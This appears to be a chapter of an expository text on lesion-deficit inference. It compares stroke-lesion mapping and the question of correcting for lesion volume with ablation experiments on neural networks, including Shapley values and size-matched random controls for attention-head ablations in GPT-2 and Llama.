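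Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, used real lesions and invented deficits to measure how large such errors are. They took scans of 581 stroke patients, picked one voxel as the true location of a function, and counted every patient whose lesion covered that voxel as impaired. They then ran the usual voxel-by-voxel analysis and measured the distance from the true voxel to the centre of the region it identified. They repeated this for 90,469 voxels. The error averaged 15.7 mm, enough to put a function in the wrong lobe, and its direction followed the branches of the arteries. Larger samples would not help, since they would add more strokes with the same pattern.

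More realistic assumptions did not reduce the error. When a deficit required damage to at least a fifth of a whole cortical area, the average error was 15.9 mm. Mah and colleagues also simulated a deficit that followed damage to either of two areas, one in the frontal lobe and one in the parietal lobe. The map placed the deficit mostly outside both areas, with its centre in the temporal lobe. Earlier researchers had reported this temporal region as the site of spatial neglect, a disorder in which patients ignore one side of space. A machine-learning method that considered all voxels together found the two correct areas, but it may not succeed with more complicated arrangements.

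Lesion volume had no causal role in these simulations. Xu, Jha and Nachev (2018) argue in *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping* that correcting for it therefore cannot remove the error. The error depends on which voxels tend to be damaged together, and a single number for each patient does not contain that information.

### Location and size in aphasia

Lesion volume predicts many real deficits. In *Relative contributions of lesion location and lesion size*, Thye and Mirman (2018) studied 128 people with aphasia, a loss of language ability, after a left-hemisphere stroke. They analysed five scores. Two were broad measures, one of overall aphasia severity and one of picture naming. The other three, for semantics, speech production and speech recognition, came from a statistical analysis that grouped 17 language tests by how their scores varied together.

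They divided the participants into eight groups. For each group in turn, they used the other seven to find the brain region most closely related to a score, then calculated how much of that region was covered by the lesion of each person in the remaining group. Testing each region on people who had not been used to define it kept a chance pattern in the seven groups from counting as a success. They found the regions both with voxel-by-voxel tests and with a method that looks for a set of voxels that jointly predict the score.

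| Score | Variance that lesion size explained | Correlation with damage to the region, after allowing for size (voxel-by-voxel; joint method) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall severity | 31% | −0.04; −0.16 |
| Picture naming | 21% | −0.02; −0.02 |
| Semantics | 10% | 0.13; −0.16 |
| Speech production | 8% | −0.20; −0.26 |
| Speech recognition | 0.1% | −0.23; −0.28 |

A negative correlation means that people with more damage to the region scored lower. Only the correlations for speech production and speech recognition were statistically significant. Knowing the lesion's location as well as its size improved the prediction for these two abilities, but not reliably for naming or overall severity.

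Lesion location may still matter for naming. Naming a picture draws on several abilities, so lesions in many places can disrupt it, much as lesions in many places could disrupt a rat's maze habit. The region that the joint method identified for naming spread over much of the area supplied by one large artery. Damage to more of that region was therefore nearly the same thing as a larger lesion, and the data could not separate the effect of location from that of size.

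Thye and Mirman had already corrected for volume when they looked for the regions, by giving each damaged voxel less weight in a large lesion than in a small one, but lesion size was still the main predictor of the broad scores. So they tried a stricter correction, in which they removed from the behavioural scores everything that lesion size could predict and mapped what was left. The effects for naming and overall severity disappeared, as they expected, but so did large parts of the effects for the other scores, including the two speech abilities that location had helped to predict. They concluded that this correction may be too conservative.

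A little algebra shows why it can be. Suppose damage to one region lowers the score by b points, volume has no effect of its own, and damage to the region has a correlation of ρ with volume. Removing volume from the scores also removes the part of the region's effect that volume can predict. The estimated effect is then

b · (1 − ρ²).

The analysis recovers 73% of the true effect when the correlation is 0.52, but only 19% when it is 0.9. Putting the region and volume into the same regression avoids this bias in the simple case, because the regression estimates both effects together. However, the estimate becomes less precise as the correlation grows.

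### The case for correcting

Anyone who ignores lesion volume risks mistaking a sign of a large stroke for the cause of a deficit. Thye and Mirman point out that people with larger lesions in the left hemisphere tend to do worse on every language task. They cite three simulation studies as clear evidence that accurate mapping requires some control for volume. Xu and colleagues reject the usual correction but describe the reasoning behind it, which is that losing brain tissue may have a general effect wherever it happens, and removing that effect should make the specific ones easier to see.

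In Sperber and colleagues' sample of 183 patients, a correlation of about 0.3 between damage at a voxel and a score was enough to pass their significance threshold. If a deficit depended only on lesion volume, every voxel whose damage correlated with volume by more than about 0.3 would tend to appear on the map, despite having no special connection to the deficit. Adding volume to the regression would remove these voxels. Volume also predicted some of the real scores well, correlating at 0.55 with the number of targets that patients missed in a test of attention.

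The correction can also change which regions appear important. Rajashekar and colleagues describe a study of 216 stroke patients in which the right hemisphere seemed to contribute to disability until the researchers corrected for lesion volume. If right-hemisphere strokes must be larger to cause the same disability, the apparent contribution may have reflected lesion size. Alternatively, the correction may have removed a real effect, which is the risk that concerns its critics.

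### The case against volume as an ordinary covariate

Age and sex are separate facts about a patient, but lesion volume is the sum of the damage at all the voxels:

volume = L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ.

Comparing patients with equal lesion volumes therefore means comparing damage at one voxel with the same amount of damage elsewhere. This is sensible for a localisation claim, which is comparative anyway. But the arteries determine where the other damage occurs. Suppose areas X and Y are equally important for a task, and every large stroke destroys one or the other. All the patients with large strokes then have the same deficit, so comparing them with each other shows no effect of either area. Detecting an effect would require large strokes that missed both areas, which don't exist in this example.

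Correcting for volume can make harmless damage look beneficial. Among patients with equally large lesions, someone with more damage in a harmless area must have less damage elsewhere, and so perhaps less in the area where damage causes the deficit. In their real patients, Sperber and colleagues found voxels where damage went with better performance once they had controlled for volume. When such a pattern appears only after the correction, the correction is the more likely cause. A real benefit is still possible, because a second lesion can occasionally relieve a deficit. Xu and colleagues mention a case in which damage to one side of the brain reversed the spatial neglect that damage to the other side had caused.

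Sperber, in *The strange role of brain lesion size in cognitive neuropsychology*, argues that there can be no generally valid account of how lesion size, lesion location and deficits cause one another, and that controlling for size helps only in some situations. The simulation described earlier supports the second point. Sperber and colleagues placed a sphere with a radius of 1 cm at random in the brain and gave worse scores, on average, to all patients whose lesions touched it, so location alone caused the deficit. Controlling for volume cut the significant voxels from 584 to 11. Such a sphere contains roughly 520 voxels, so the uncorrected map was about the right size. The few voxels that survived the correction were no more likely to lie inside the sphere than those on the uncorrected map.

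The loss was probably so large because volume helps to predict who has the deficit. A large lesion is more likely than a small one to touch a sphere anywhere in the brain, and damage at any single voxel only imperfectly indicates whether it did. The regression can then attribute to volume an effect that comes from damage to the sphere. The correction also lowered the statistics much more at some locations than at others, with the largest drops where damage correlated most strongly with volume.

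Sperber and colleagues also tested covariates that did affect the score directly. In separate simulations, they made older patients, men, or patients with high blood pressure do worse. Controlling for the relevant variable increased the number of significant voxels but did not make the results more accurate. They put the simulation for volume in a supplement, explaining that volume is already associated with a deficit even when only location causes it, so adding a direct effect makes the relation between the two very hard to trace. The sphere simulation therefore shows how many voxels the correction loses when volume has no direct effect on the score, but can't show how much the correction helps when volume has one.

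On real scores, the choice of correction largely determined the result. For a test in which patients copied drawings, the maps with and without volume control had an overlap score of 0.003, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical maps). For the attention test, almost nothing remained on the map after correcting for volume. When the scores were shuffled so that no true relation to location could exist, every covariate tested increased the number of voxels that falsely appeared to matter, and volume increased it most.

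Simulations by different groups have given conflicting results. Xu and colleagues dispute the method of one study in which removing the effect of volume reduced errors of location. The study excluded voxels that fewer than 5% of lesions covered. These tend to lie far from the main arteries, where errors are larger, so excluding them lowers the average error without improving the map. Xu and colleagues add that an average error of 11.5 mm, which Sperber and Karnath had reported under idealised conditions, could still put a function in the wrong lobe. This point counts against voxel-by-voxel mapping in general more than against correcting for volume, since a correction can be worth making even if it leaves a large error.

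The two sides partly address different questions. Controlling for volume protects against a general effect of losing tissue, but it does the most harm when the function depends on regions that large strokes usually damage. A researcher studying a new deficit does not know which situation applies. Sperber and colleagues recommend that researchers justify the correction, report results with and without it, and discuss any marked disagreement. Their patients had fairly mild strokes. They tested volume only as a regression covariate and leave open whether stratifying by volume would behave the same way.

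### What carries over to networks

Xu and colleagues imagine a disease that destroys a single, randomly chosen voxel in each patient. Lesion mapping would then be free of the bias that blood vessels cause, and more patients would make the map more accurate. No such disease exists, but anyone with access to a network's weights can do the equivalent by ablating one randomly chosen component at a time. The balanced design described earlier also leaves no correlation between lesion size and location to correct for.

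Repeating a lesion is just as easy in a network. Researchers can ablate it in a thousand different ways, restoring the original weights each time, and compare every result with the same intact network. A stroke patient usually has one lesion and no test score from before it, so researchers have to compare people who also differ in age, education and health. The brain also reorganises after an injury. The participants in the aphasia study had lived with their injuries for more than four years on average, so their scores reflected recovery as well as damage. An ablated network doesn't change unless someone retrains it.

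Researchers can choose which parts of a neural network to ablate, but ablating whole layers recreates a problem from stroke studies, where brain regions supplied by the same artery tend to be damaged together. When parts always fail together, their effects cannot be told apart, and one that matters can make its neighbours look important. Smaller ablations in varied combinations can separate these effects. They also help when two components can each do a job alone, so that disabling either one has no effect but disabling both does. A researcher can test this directly, without waiting for a patient with the right pair of lesions.

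Stroke volume depends partly on which artery was blocked, so it is more like internal disturbance or output damage than like the number of weights removed. What happened to the simulated sphere could therefore happen to a component's effect when researchers control for disturbance or output damage. Broad test scores can mislead in networks, as they do in patients, because almost any large ablation may lower the score on a benchmark that draws on many abilities. A narrower test is more likely to show which part a particular ability depends on.

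## Experiments that vary the amount and the place of damage independently

The balanced design described earlier removes the correlation between place and extent in advance. A factorial design extends this to many places and extents. Researchers damage every place at every extent and repeat each combination equally often. They can then pool the results across extents without confounding place with extent, because the pooled difference between two places equals the unweighted average of their differences at each extent.

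The design also produces a curve of loss against extent for each place. If the curves for two places diverge or cross, the effect of place depends on extent, which an experiment at one extent would miss. Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, divided one layer of a robot's control network into ten groups of units and disabled one group at a time. Only a few of these removals changed the robot's movements much, and none abolished a movement. Groups of a different size might have given different results, and Lillian and colleagues name group size as a limitation.

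A factorial design balances only the kind of extent the researcher sets, usually the amount removed. Internal disturbance and output damage can still differ greatly between ablated locations.

### Graded damage in a network that reads words

The approach is older than language models. *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) describes an experiment that Hinton and Shallice published in 1991, which simulated a reading disorder in which patients may read "river" as "ocean". The network had 28 units for letters, 40 intermediate units and 68 units for features of meaning, such as being green or living in woods. Another 60 "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and pulled an approximate meaning towards the nearest one the network had learned.

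Hinton and Shallice trained the network on 40 short words, then lesioned its sets of units and connections at a range of severities. They made ten random lesions of each type and tested all 40 words after each one. Lesions in nearly every place produced visual errors (reading "cat" as "cot"), semantic errors ("dog") and mixed errors ("rat") more often than chance would. The location of the lesion mainly affected the proportions of these errors, with damage near the letter units producing relatively more visual errors and damage near the meaning units relatively more semantic ones.

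Two of the lesions did similar damage to the network's output, so they can be compared. Removing every connection from the meaning units to the clean-up units left 40% of responses correct, and removing 30% of the connections from the letter units to the intermediate units left 35.3% correct. The network had only a random quarter of the possible connections between layers, so the clean-up lesion cut about 1,020 connections and the letter lesion about 84. When the network gave no answer, its pattern of meaning was still closest to the correct category in 91.7% of cases after the clean-up lesion, but in only 48.3% after the letter lesion. Guessing would have given 20%. The gap of about five points in accuracy seems much too small to explain this difference, so the lesions probably caused different kinds of deficit.

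Plaut and Shallice then trained a network on concrete and abstract words. They gave abstract words far fewer features of meaning, so these words got little help from the clean-up units and relied more on the direct path from letters to meaning. Lesions of the direct path impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, while severe lesions of the clean-up path impaired concrete words more. Both kinds of word used both paths, so the reversal did not depend on a separate module for either.

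The severity of the clean-up lesions might still have contributed to the reversal, as in the earlier example of a mild and a severe ablation. Ruling this out requires the crossed pattern, in which direct-path lesions leave fewer abstract words correct than clean-up lesions do, and clean-up lesions leave fewer concrete words correct than direct-path lesions do. Plaut and Shallice's proposed mechanism would predict this pattern.

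A location effect in one trained network may not recur in another. When Hinton and Shallice lesioned the connections from the clean-up units back to the meaning units, the network still read 75% of food words correctly but at most 34% of the words in any other category. In a second version trained from different random starting weights, the same lesion did not spare food words. Repeating the lesion many times in one network would not have revealed this, because all the repetitions would share the same training run.

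The form of damage can also affect the results. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, list five common forms: cutting connections, removing units, adding noise to weights, adding noise to activations, and shrinking all weights by a constant factor. They rebuilt a model of how people name animals and artefacts. In one version, cutting connections impaired naming in general, while adding noise to the weights impaired naming of animals more than artefacts. When they trained the model on a different set of items, cutting connections impaired naming of artefacts more. In a second model, which simulated everyday sequences of actions, all the forms except shrinking the weights had equivalent effects. Conclusions from a factorial study that uses only one form of damage may therefore hold only for that form and that set of training items.

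### Layers of an image network

Meyes and colleagues varied the location and extent of damage independently in VGG-19, the photograph classifier mentioned earlier, by removing 1%, 5%, 10% or 25% of the filters in each of its 16 convolutional layers. They removed filters in groups with similar weights, using every filter in a layer once as the starting point for a group. Removing more filters generally did more harm. Layers 33 and 46 (the numbering counts other operations too) were the most sensitive, but they stood out less at 25% than at 10%, as losses in layers 7, 17 and 20 had also grown sharply. A study that used only the larger ablations would have found a weaker effect of location.

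The ranking of the layers also varied with the category of photograph. At 10%, ablations in layers 7 and 20 harmed one category much more than the average category, while ablations in layer 33 harmed it less than average. A difference in overall damage could still explain this apparent crossed pattern, because it compares categories within each layer rather than layers within each category.

### Forty layers of a picture-naming model

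Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger factorial experiment in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*. They used LLaVA 1.6, an openly available model that answers questions about images. They left its vision system intact and damaged one layer at a time in its language model, which has 40 layers and about 13 billion weights. They asked each damaged version to name pictures from the Philadelphia Naming Test, a standard test for people with aphasia. The intact model named 158 of the 175 pictures correctly, so they tested the damaged versions on only those and scaled the counts up to 175.

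In this experiment a unit is one of the 5,120 dimensions of a layer's hidden representation, together with all the weights in the layer that line up with it. The damage consists of random noise. Each affected weight w becomes

w · (1 + ε), with ε drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

Yang and colleagues crossed the 40 layers with ten proportions of damaged units, from 10% to 100%, and ten values of σ, from 1.1 to 2.0. They ran each of the 4,000 combinations with 50 random seeds, which gave 200,000 damaged models. All the layers have the same shape, so equal proportions also mean equal numbers of weights, unlike in VGG-19 or in a comparison of the key and gate matrices. The noise is strong even at σ = 1.1, where the median change is about three-quarters of the weight's own size and about 18% of the affected weights change sign.

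A trained classifier sorted the model's answers into seven categories: correct answers, semantic errors, formal errors (real words that sound like the target), mixed errors, unrelated words, neologisms (strings that are not words) and no response. The classifier agreed with speech-language pathologists on 89% of responses.

With half the units damaged, the type of error at a given noise level depended on the layer. After damage to layers 0 to 9, the model mostly gave no response. Semantic errors were most common after damage to layers 17 to 29, and neologisms after heavy noise in layers 28 to 39. Damage to layers 25 to 39 often left answers correct until σ passed about 1.6.

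However, overall accuracy also depended on the layer. Averaged over all settings, the model named 20.2% of pictures correctly after damage to layer 0 and 71.9% after damage to layer 39. The errors also changed with severity, which Yang and colleagues measure as the proportion of damaged units times σ. Accuracy fell from 96.5% at the lowest severity to 0.6% at the highest. It fell below 50% at a severity of 0.73, and neologisms became more common than correct answers at 1.21. Damage to an early layer could therefore produce different errors because it disturbs the output more. If so, heavier damage to a late layer would produce the same errors.

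Some of the evidence favours this explanation. Published examples include a semantic error ("corn" for peas) after damage to 10% of layer 4, and a mixed error ("pencil" for pen) after the lightest damage to layer 0. Early layers can therefore produce errors more typical of damage to later layers, at least when the damage is light. The maps of errors by layer also exaggerate the separation, because the colours for each error category are scaled to that category's maximum. They show where each type of error is most common, but not whether it outnumbers the others there. According to the paper's discussion, neologisms made up 50% to 81% of errors at each of the 40 layers.

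Other evidence suggests that the place of damage matters. As damage to layers 30 to 39 increased, answers changed gradually from correct to semantic errors to neologisms. As damage to layers 0 to 9 increased, they quickly gave way to neologisms and missing responses. If missing responses are rare after late-layer damage at every level of accuracy, total disturbance cannot fully explain this difference. However, the paper's descriptions of heavy damage conflict. In one passage, missing responses dominate at the highest damage, and in another they peak at intermediate damage and then give way to neologisms.

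Comparing layers at equal accuracy would do much to settle the question. One could find the settings at which damage to layer 5 leaves half the pictures correctly named, find the matching settings for layer 35, and compare the errors on the remaining half. Yang and colleagues instead compare layers at the same proportion of damaged units and the same noise level, σ. Their severity score would be a poor substitute for accuracy, because the length of the change in the weights grows with σ times the square root of the proportion. Damaging 30% of the units at σ = 2.0 and 50% at σ = 1.2 both give a severity of 0.6, but the weights change by 29% more in the first case. On the present evidence, much of the difference between layers probably reflects how badly the same settings disrupt them, though the missing responses after early damage may be an exception.

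### Matching the model to patients

Yang and colleagues aimed to reproduce the errors of real patients. For each of 278 people with aphasia after a left-hemisphere stroke, they searched all the damaged models for one with similar counts in the seven categories. A count matched if it fell within a tolerance based on how much people's results varied when they took the test twice. They found a model that matched at least six categories for 97.8% of the patients and all seven for 79.5%.

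The tolerances are generous for the rarer errors. The tolerance for neologisms is about 23 responses, and the average patient produced 14, so a model that produced none would still match that patient in this category. Five randomly chosen combinations were enough to match 34.9% of patients in at least six categories. The model failed mainly on formal errors, which made up at most about 8% of its responses in the most susceptible layer, compared with 38% for patients whose dominant error type was formal.

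A good match between a model's errors and a patient's does not identify where the damage was. One patient's errors matched those of a model with the lightest damage to layer 10, and also those of a model with 30% of layer 34 damaged at σ = 1.6. Different combinations of place and extent can produce similar error profiles, even though the experiment varied the two independently. For this reason, Yang and colleagues do not draw conclusions about a patient's brain from the best-fitting layer.

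The match also depended on which units the noise hit. The 97.8% figure uses the best of the 50 seeds for each patient's chosen combination of layer, proportion and noise. With the median result across seeds, only 55.8% of patients matched in at least six categories. The same amount of damage to the same layer could therefore produce quite different errors. Yang and colleagues also report that the seed explained only 0.1% of the variation in the number of matched categories, but that analysis searched all 4,000 combinations again for each seed. It shows that every seed gives a good match at some combination, without measuring how much the choice of units matters when the combination is fixed.

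In another test, they damaged the units whose activity varied most during picture naming and compared the results with damage to equal numbers of random units. The shares of patients matched in at least six categories were 58.3% and 59.4%, respectively. This is weak evidence that the choice of units is unimportant, because the two sets overlap. When 60% of units are damaged, a random set contains on average 60% of the selected units, and at 100% the sets are identical. The test also measures only whether a match exists among the 4,000 combinations. Damaging the selected units could impair the network much more than damaging random ones at the same setting and still yield as many matches at a different setting.

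Yang and colleagues compared three forms of damage on a smaller group of 81 patients:

| Form of damage | Seeds | Patients matched in at least six categories | Patients matched in all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 10 | 80.7% | 36.5% |
| Ablation | 6 | 56.2% | 26.5% |
| Zeroing | 9 | 54.2% | 6.7% |

They attribute the advantage of noise to its graded effects. It may also come from the larger search, since noise was tried at ten values of σ for every combination of layer and proportion, while a weight set to zero has no noise level to vary. The difference between ablation and zeroing is harder to explain, because the paper describes both as setting the weights of the chosen units to zero, so the same units should give the same result. Different random draws or an unreported difference in the code may be responsible. Another summary in the same supplement gives matches in at least six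 categories for 99.9% of patients with noise, 84.6% with ablation and 91.1% with zeroing. Noise comes first in both summaries, but the comparison doesn't equalise how much each form of damage disturbs the network.

### Parts that can replace one another

Damaging one layer or unit at a time, however thoroughly, can miss the importance of a component if another can compensate for it. Plaut and Shallice recount an early experiment in which Hinton and Sejnowski trained a network to connect 20 words with their meanings through 20 intermediate units. Removing one of these units made only 1.4% of the responses wrong. Twenty such losses add up to 28 percentage points, but removing all 20 units together would cut every route from the letters to the meanings.

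Meyes and colleagues tested pairs of units in their small digit-recognition network. Removing units 12 and 19 together made the network misclassify more than half of the 6s that it had classified correctly after losing either unit alone. They interpret such results as redundancy, meaning that either unit can compensate for the loss of the other. Removing a pair could also improve accuracy by more than the separate removals combined. Accuracy on the digit 5 rose by 3.14 points without unit 5 and by 0.45 points without unit 10, but by 5.16 points without both.

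Removing two units is also a larger ablation than removing one, so extent is a possible confound here too. If the network tolerates light damage but fails once the damage passes a threshold, removing almost any two units will do more harm than the sum of the harm from removing each alone. To support a claim that two particular units back each other up, this excess harm should be larger for them than for other pairs whose individual removals do similar harm.

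### Shapley values as a stratified estimate

A more systematic approach is to ablate many combinations of parts and compute each part's Shapley value, a measure from cooperative game theory. Keinan and colleagues adapted this measure to lesion research in 2004, and Fakhar and Hilgetag applied it to an artificial neural network in 2022.

Suppose a network has n parts, and let v(S) be its performance when the parts in the set S are intact and all the others are ablated. Start with every part ablated and restore them one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value of part i is the average gain in performance at the moment when i is restored, taken over all possible orders. It can be rewritten as follows:

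1. In a random order, part i is equally likely to occupy any of the n positions. The number of other parts already intact, k, is therefore equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n − 1.
2. For a given k, every set of k other parts is equally likely to be the intact one. The expected gain is the ordinary average of v(S with i) − v(S) over all those sets. Call this mᵢ(k).
3. Averaging over the n possible values of k gives the Shapley value:

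φᵢ = (1/n) · [ mᵢ(0) + mᵢ(1) + … + mᵢ(n − 1) ].

A Shapley value is therefore a stratified estimate. The strata are the numbers of other parts still intact, and each one has a weight of 1/n. Subtracting the value of part B from that of part A cancels every term in which both are intact or both are ablated. This leaves

φ_A − φ_B = average over r of [ mean loss(A and r others ablated) − mean loss(B and the same r others ablated) ],

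where r runs from 0 to n − 2 and every value of r counts equally. The formula compares ablations of A and B only when they remove the same number of parts. Overlap is complete, because for every r there are ablations that include A without B and others that include B without A.

The larger ablations are useful, for example, when parts of a network are redundant. Suppose a network has two parts, A and B, and either can do the whole task, so performance is 1 if at least one part is intact and 0 otherwise. Ablating either part alone leaves performance at 1, so single ablations would suggest that neither part matters. But A contributes 1 when B is missing and 0 when B is intact, so its Shapley value is (1 + 0)/2 = ½, as is B's. The two values add up to 1, the difference in performance between the intact and fully ablated networks. Shapley values always add up to this difference, unlike the single-unit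 losses in Hinton and Sejnowski's network.

The average cannot distinguish redundancy from other arrangements:

| How the two parts work | Loss from ablating A alone | A's gain with B missing | A's gain with B intact | A's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Each does half the work | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ |

Reporting only the last column would make three very different networks look the same. Reporting the gains mᵢ(k) separately for each k avoids this. It also reveals parts that help a badly damaged network but hinder an almost intact one. The gains from such parts could otherwise average to zero.

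Equal weights are not obviously right either. If the parts are the 40 layers of a language model, only one of the 40 strata describes removing a single layer from an otherwise intact model. Half the weight falls on networks in which fewer than 20 of the other 39 layers are intact. Such networks may produce nothing intelligible, so restoring a layer would gain nothing, or would have effects that reveal little about how the intact model works. Someone interested in light damage could average only the strata in which most layers are intact, although the result would no longer be a Shapley value.

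Researchers also have to sample the orders of restoration, because forty layers can be intact or ablated in about 1.1 trillion ways. A thousand random orders would require about 39,000 ablated models, less than a fifth of the number in the picture-naming experiment, and would give 1,000 gains for each layer. That may be enough to estimate a layer's overall average gain, but each stratum would contain only about 25 gains, so the estimates for individual strata would be much less certain.

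Shapley values also depend on how the researcher divides the network. Suppose the researcher splits B in the redundant network above into two parts, B₁ and B₂, and B works only when both are intact. A now adds 1 when at most one half of B is intact and 0 when both are, so its value rises from ½ to ⅔. Each half of B gets a value of ⅙. A now appears to matter twice as much as the two halves combined, although the network has not changed.

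## Comparisons with random ablations of the same number of parts

Estimating a Shapley value for every part of a network takes many ablations. Researchers often start from a shorter list, such as a few attention heads that seem important for a task, and want to know whether ablating the same number of other heads would do as much harm. The usual test is a size-matched random control, in which they also ablate randomly chosen sets with as many parts as the target set.

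### How the control works

Suppose a researcher wants to find the five heads that matter most for a task in a network with 144 heads. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the test items at random into a discovery set and a held-out set.
2. Ablate each head in turn on the discovery items, and take the five whose removal does the most harm as the target set.
3. Draw a large number B of random sets of five heads, for example 1,000.
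4. Measure the harm from the target set and from each random set on the held-out items.
5. Count the random sets that did at least as much harm as the target set. If there are k of them, then

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1).

The formula treats the target set as one more draw. If its five heads were no different from a random five, the set would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all B + 1 sets, so its chance of ranking in the top k + 1 would be (k + 1)/(B + 1). The smallest possible p is therefore 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.001 with 1,000 draws, 0.05 with 19, and 0.17 with five. With only five draws, no target set could reach significance, however much damage ablating it did.

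The held-out items are necessary because ablating some heads lowers performance on the discovery items only by chance, and this effect disappears on new items. The researcher chose the five heads with the largest single-head losses on the discovery items, so the target set has the highest average single-head loss on those items among the roughly 481 million possible sets of five heads from 144. Comparing it with random sets on the same items would give the smallest possible p even if no head had any real effect.

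### Drawing from the same layers

Because harm also varies with depth, the random heads should come from the same layers as the target heads. If the target heads are mostly in the first two layers and the random heads are scattered over all twelve, a difference in harm could come from the difference in layers. A layer-matched control replaces each target head with a non-target head from the same layer, without using any head twice. This stratifies the comparison by layer, and it works only if each layer has at least as many non-target heads as target heads. If the target set included seven of a layer's twelve heads, only five would be left to replace them.

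In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) were already comparing groups of neurons with random sets of the same size from the same layer. They clustered the neurons of image classifiers, using either the weights between neurons or the correlations in their activity, and then divided the clusters by layer. They disabled each group and compared the drop in performance with the drops from 19 such random sets. The groups did more harm than their random sets disproportionately often, but the typical group was not always more harmful than the typical random set. Both can be true if a few groups matter a great deal and many others matter less than random sets.

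Hod and colleagues chose the groups without measuring the harm from disabling them, so luck in the selection could not favour the groups. Their test was also fairly hard to pass, since neurons with strong connections to one another would not necessarily matter more than others. The test is much easier to pass when researchers choose target sets because disabling them causes harm.

### Five heads in GPT-2

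Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, applied the full procedure to GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Each prompt in the target task listed four common words and then repeated the first three, and the model predicted the fourth correctly 99.5% of the time. With accuracy this high, an ablation can greatly lower the probability of the correct word without changing the model's answer, so Huang measured the fall in that word's log-probability.

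Huang used 100 sequences to select five heads and another 100 to test them. Three of the five were in the first layer, one in the second and one in the last. Only about one random set in 15,000 would have that distribution over layers, so a control without layer matching would have compared mostly early heads with heads from everywhere. Huang drew 1,000 sets of each kind, and also ran the whole procedure on DistilGPT2, a related model with six layers. The losses are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms:

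| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss from ablating a target head | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| The same for random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| The same for layer-matched heads | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| p against either control | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Selectivity of the target heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Selectivity of random heads | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| p for selectivity | 0.078 | 0.001 |

A loss of 0.412 nats multiplies the probability of the correct word by e^(−0.412), or about 0.66, so ablating a typical target head cut that probability by a third. Ablating a typical random head cut it by 3%. None of the 1,000 random or layer-matched sets did as much harm as the target set.

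The two controls are not directly comparable, because only the random sets could include target heads. In GPT-2 small, the five target heads account for about half of the random average of 0.029 nats. Ablating the other 139 heads did an average of only about 0.015 nats of harm per head, less than a third of the 0.051 for the layer-matched heads. The layer therefore matters, but it explains only a small part of the target heads' average of 0.412.

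Huang ablated the heads in both the target and control sets one at a time and averaged the losses. Each ablation therefore removes exactly one head, but this method would miss heads that can replace one another.

The target heads were almost certain to pass this test. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both halves of the data, with a correlation of 0.974, so the heads whose removal did the most harm on one half were bound to rank near the top on the other. The p-value of 0.001 confirms that heads differ reliably in how much harm their removal does, but it doesn't explain why removing these five does so much.

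Selectivity, which Huang measured as the loss on copying minus the loss on simple addition problems, is a better guide to the reason. Ablating the target heads also caused a loss of about 0.27 nats on addition, two-thirds of the loss on copying, giving a selectivity of 0.139 nats. Of the 1,000 random sets, 77 were at least as selective. Huang then repeated the experiment with 500 items per task, having committed to reporting the result whatever it was. The losses on copying again exceeded both controls, but selectivity fell to 0.056 nats, and 273 of the 1,000 random sets were at least as selective (p = 0.274). So there is no good evidence in GPT-2 small that the five heads matter more for copying than for other tasks, although there is in DistilGPT2.

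Addition is a poor comparison task for these models, because neither got a single sum right. GPT-2 small typically gave the correct answer a probability of about 1 in 1,700. General damage can lower the probability a model gives to likely words and raise the probability it gives to very unlikely ones. An ablation that did this would appear selective for copying even if it harmed every task. The high selectivity in DistilGPT2 would be more convincing if the comparison task were one the model could partly do.

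### Ablating something other than the named head

Huang began by checking an existing piece of ablation code, which turned out not to ablate single heads at all. Suppose the twelve heads in a layer compute the vectors z₁ to z₁₂, and let W₁ to W₁₂ be the blocks of the output matrix that multiply them. The attention half then writes

z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + … + z₁₂W₁₂

to the residual stream. Each term can contribute to every number in the sum. Ablating head 3 means setting z₃ to zero before the multiplication, which removes z₃W₃ and leaves the other eleven terms alone. The faulty code waited until the network had computed the sum, then zeroed the third twelfth of its numbers. This removed a slice of every head's contribution and left most of head 3's in place.

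Across the 144 heads, the correlation between the losses from the two methods was 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common. In DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001, and the top-five lists again did not overlap.

A size-matched control would probably not reveal this mistake. The faulty method zeroes as many numbers as the correct one, and a researcher would ablate the random sets in the same faulty way. If some slices of the sum reliably matter more than others, ablating the five most damaging would do more damage than ablating the random sets. The researcher would then get a small p-value but attribute the effect to the wrong heads. Finding the mistake requires checking directly which activations the ablation changes. Huang's code runs such a test before each experiment.

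### Five heads for mathematics

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence of selectivity in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. They looked for the heads that Llama 3.1 8B needs for mathematics. Testing its 1,024 heads one by one would have been slow, so they ablated about 20 at a time in 100 combinations, with each head included about equally often. They then used regression to estimate each head's separate effect, assuming that the heads' effects roughly add up.

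They made the selection on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. They then ablated the top five heads together and tested the model on the full set, on a separate set of arithmetic questions and on four general tests of language and knowledge. The table gives the changes in accuracy in percentage points, alongside those from ablating five random heads:

| Test | Five maths heads | Five random heads |
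|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −40.6 | −6.0 |
| Arithmetic | −60.2 | +0.9 |
| Average of the four general tests | −1.0 | −1.1 |

Ablating the maths heads lowered scores on the general tests no more than ablating random heads did. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros lowered maths scores by similar amounts, 36.3 and 55.4 points, so the use of zeros does not explain the drops.

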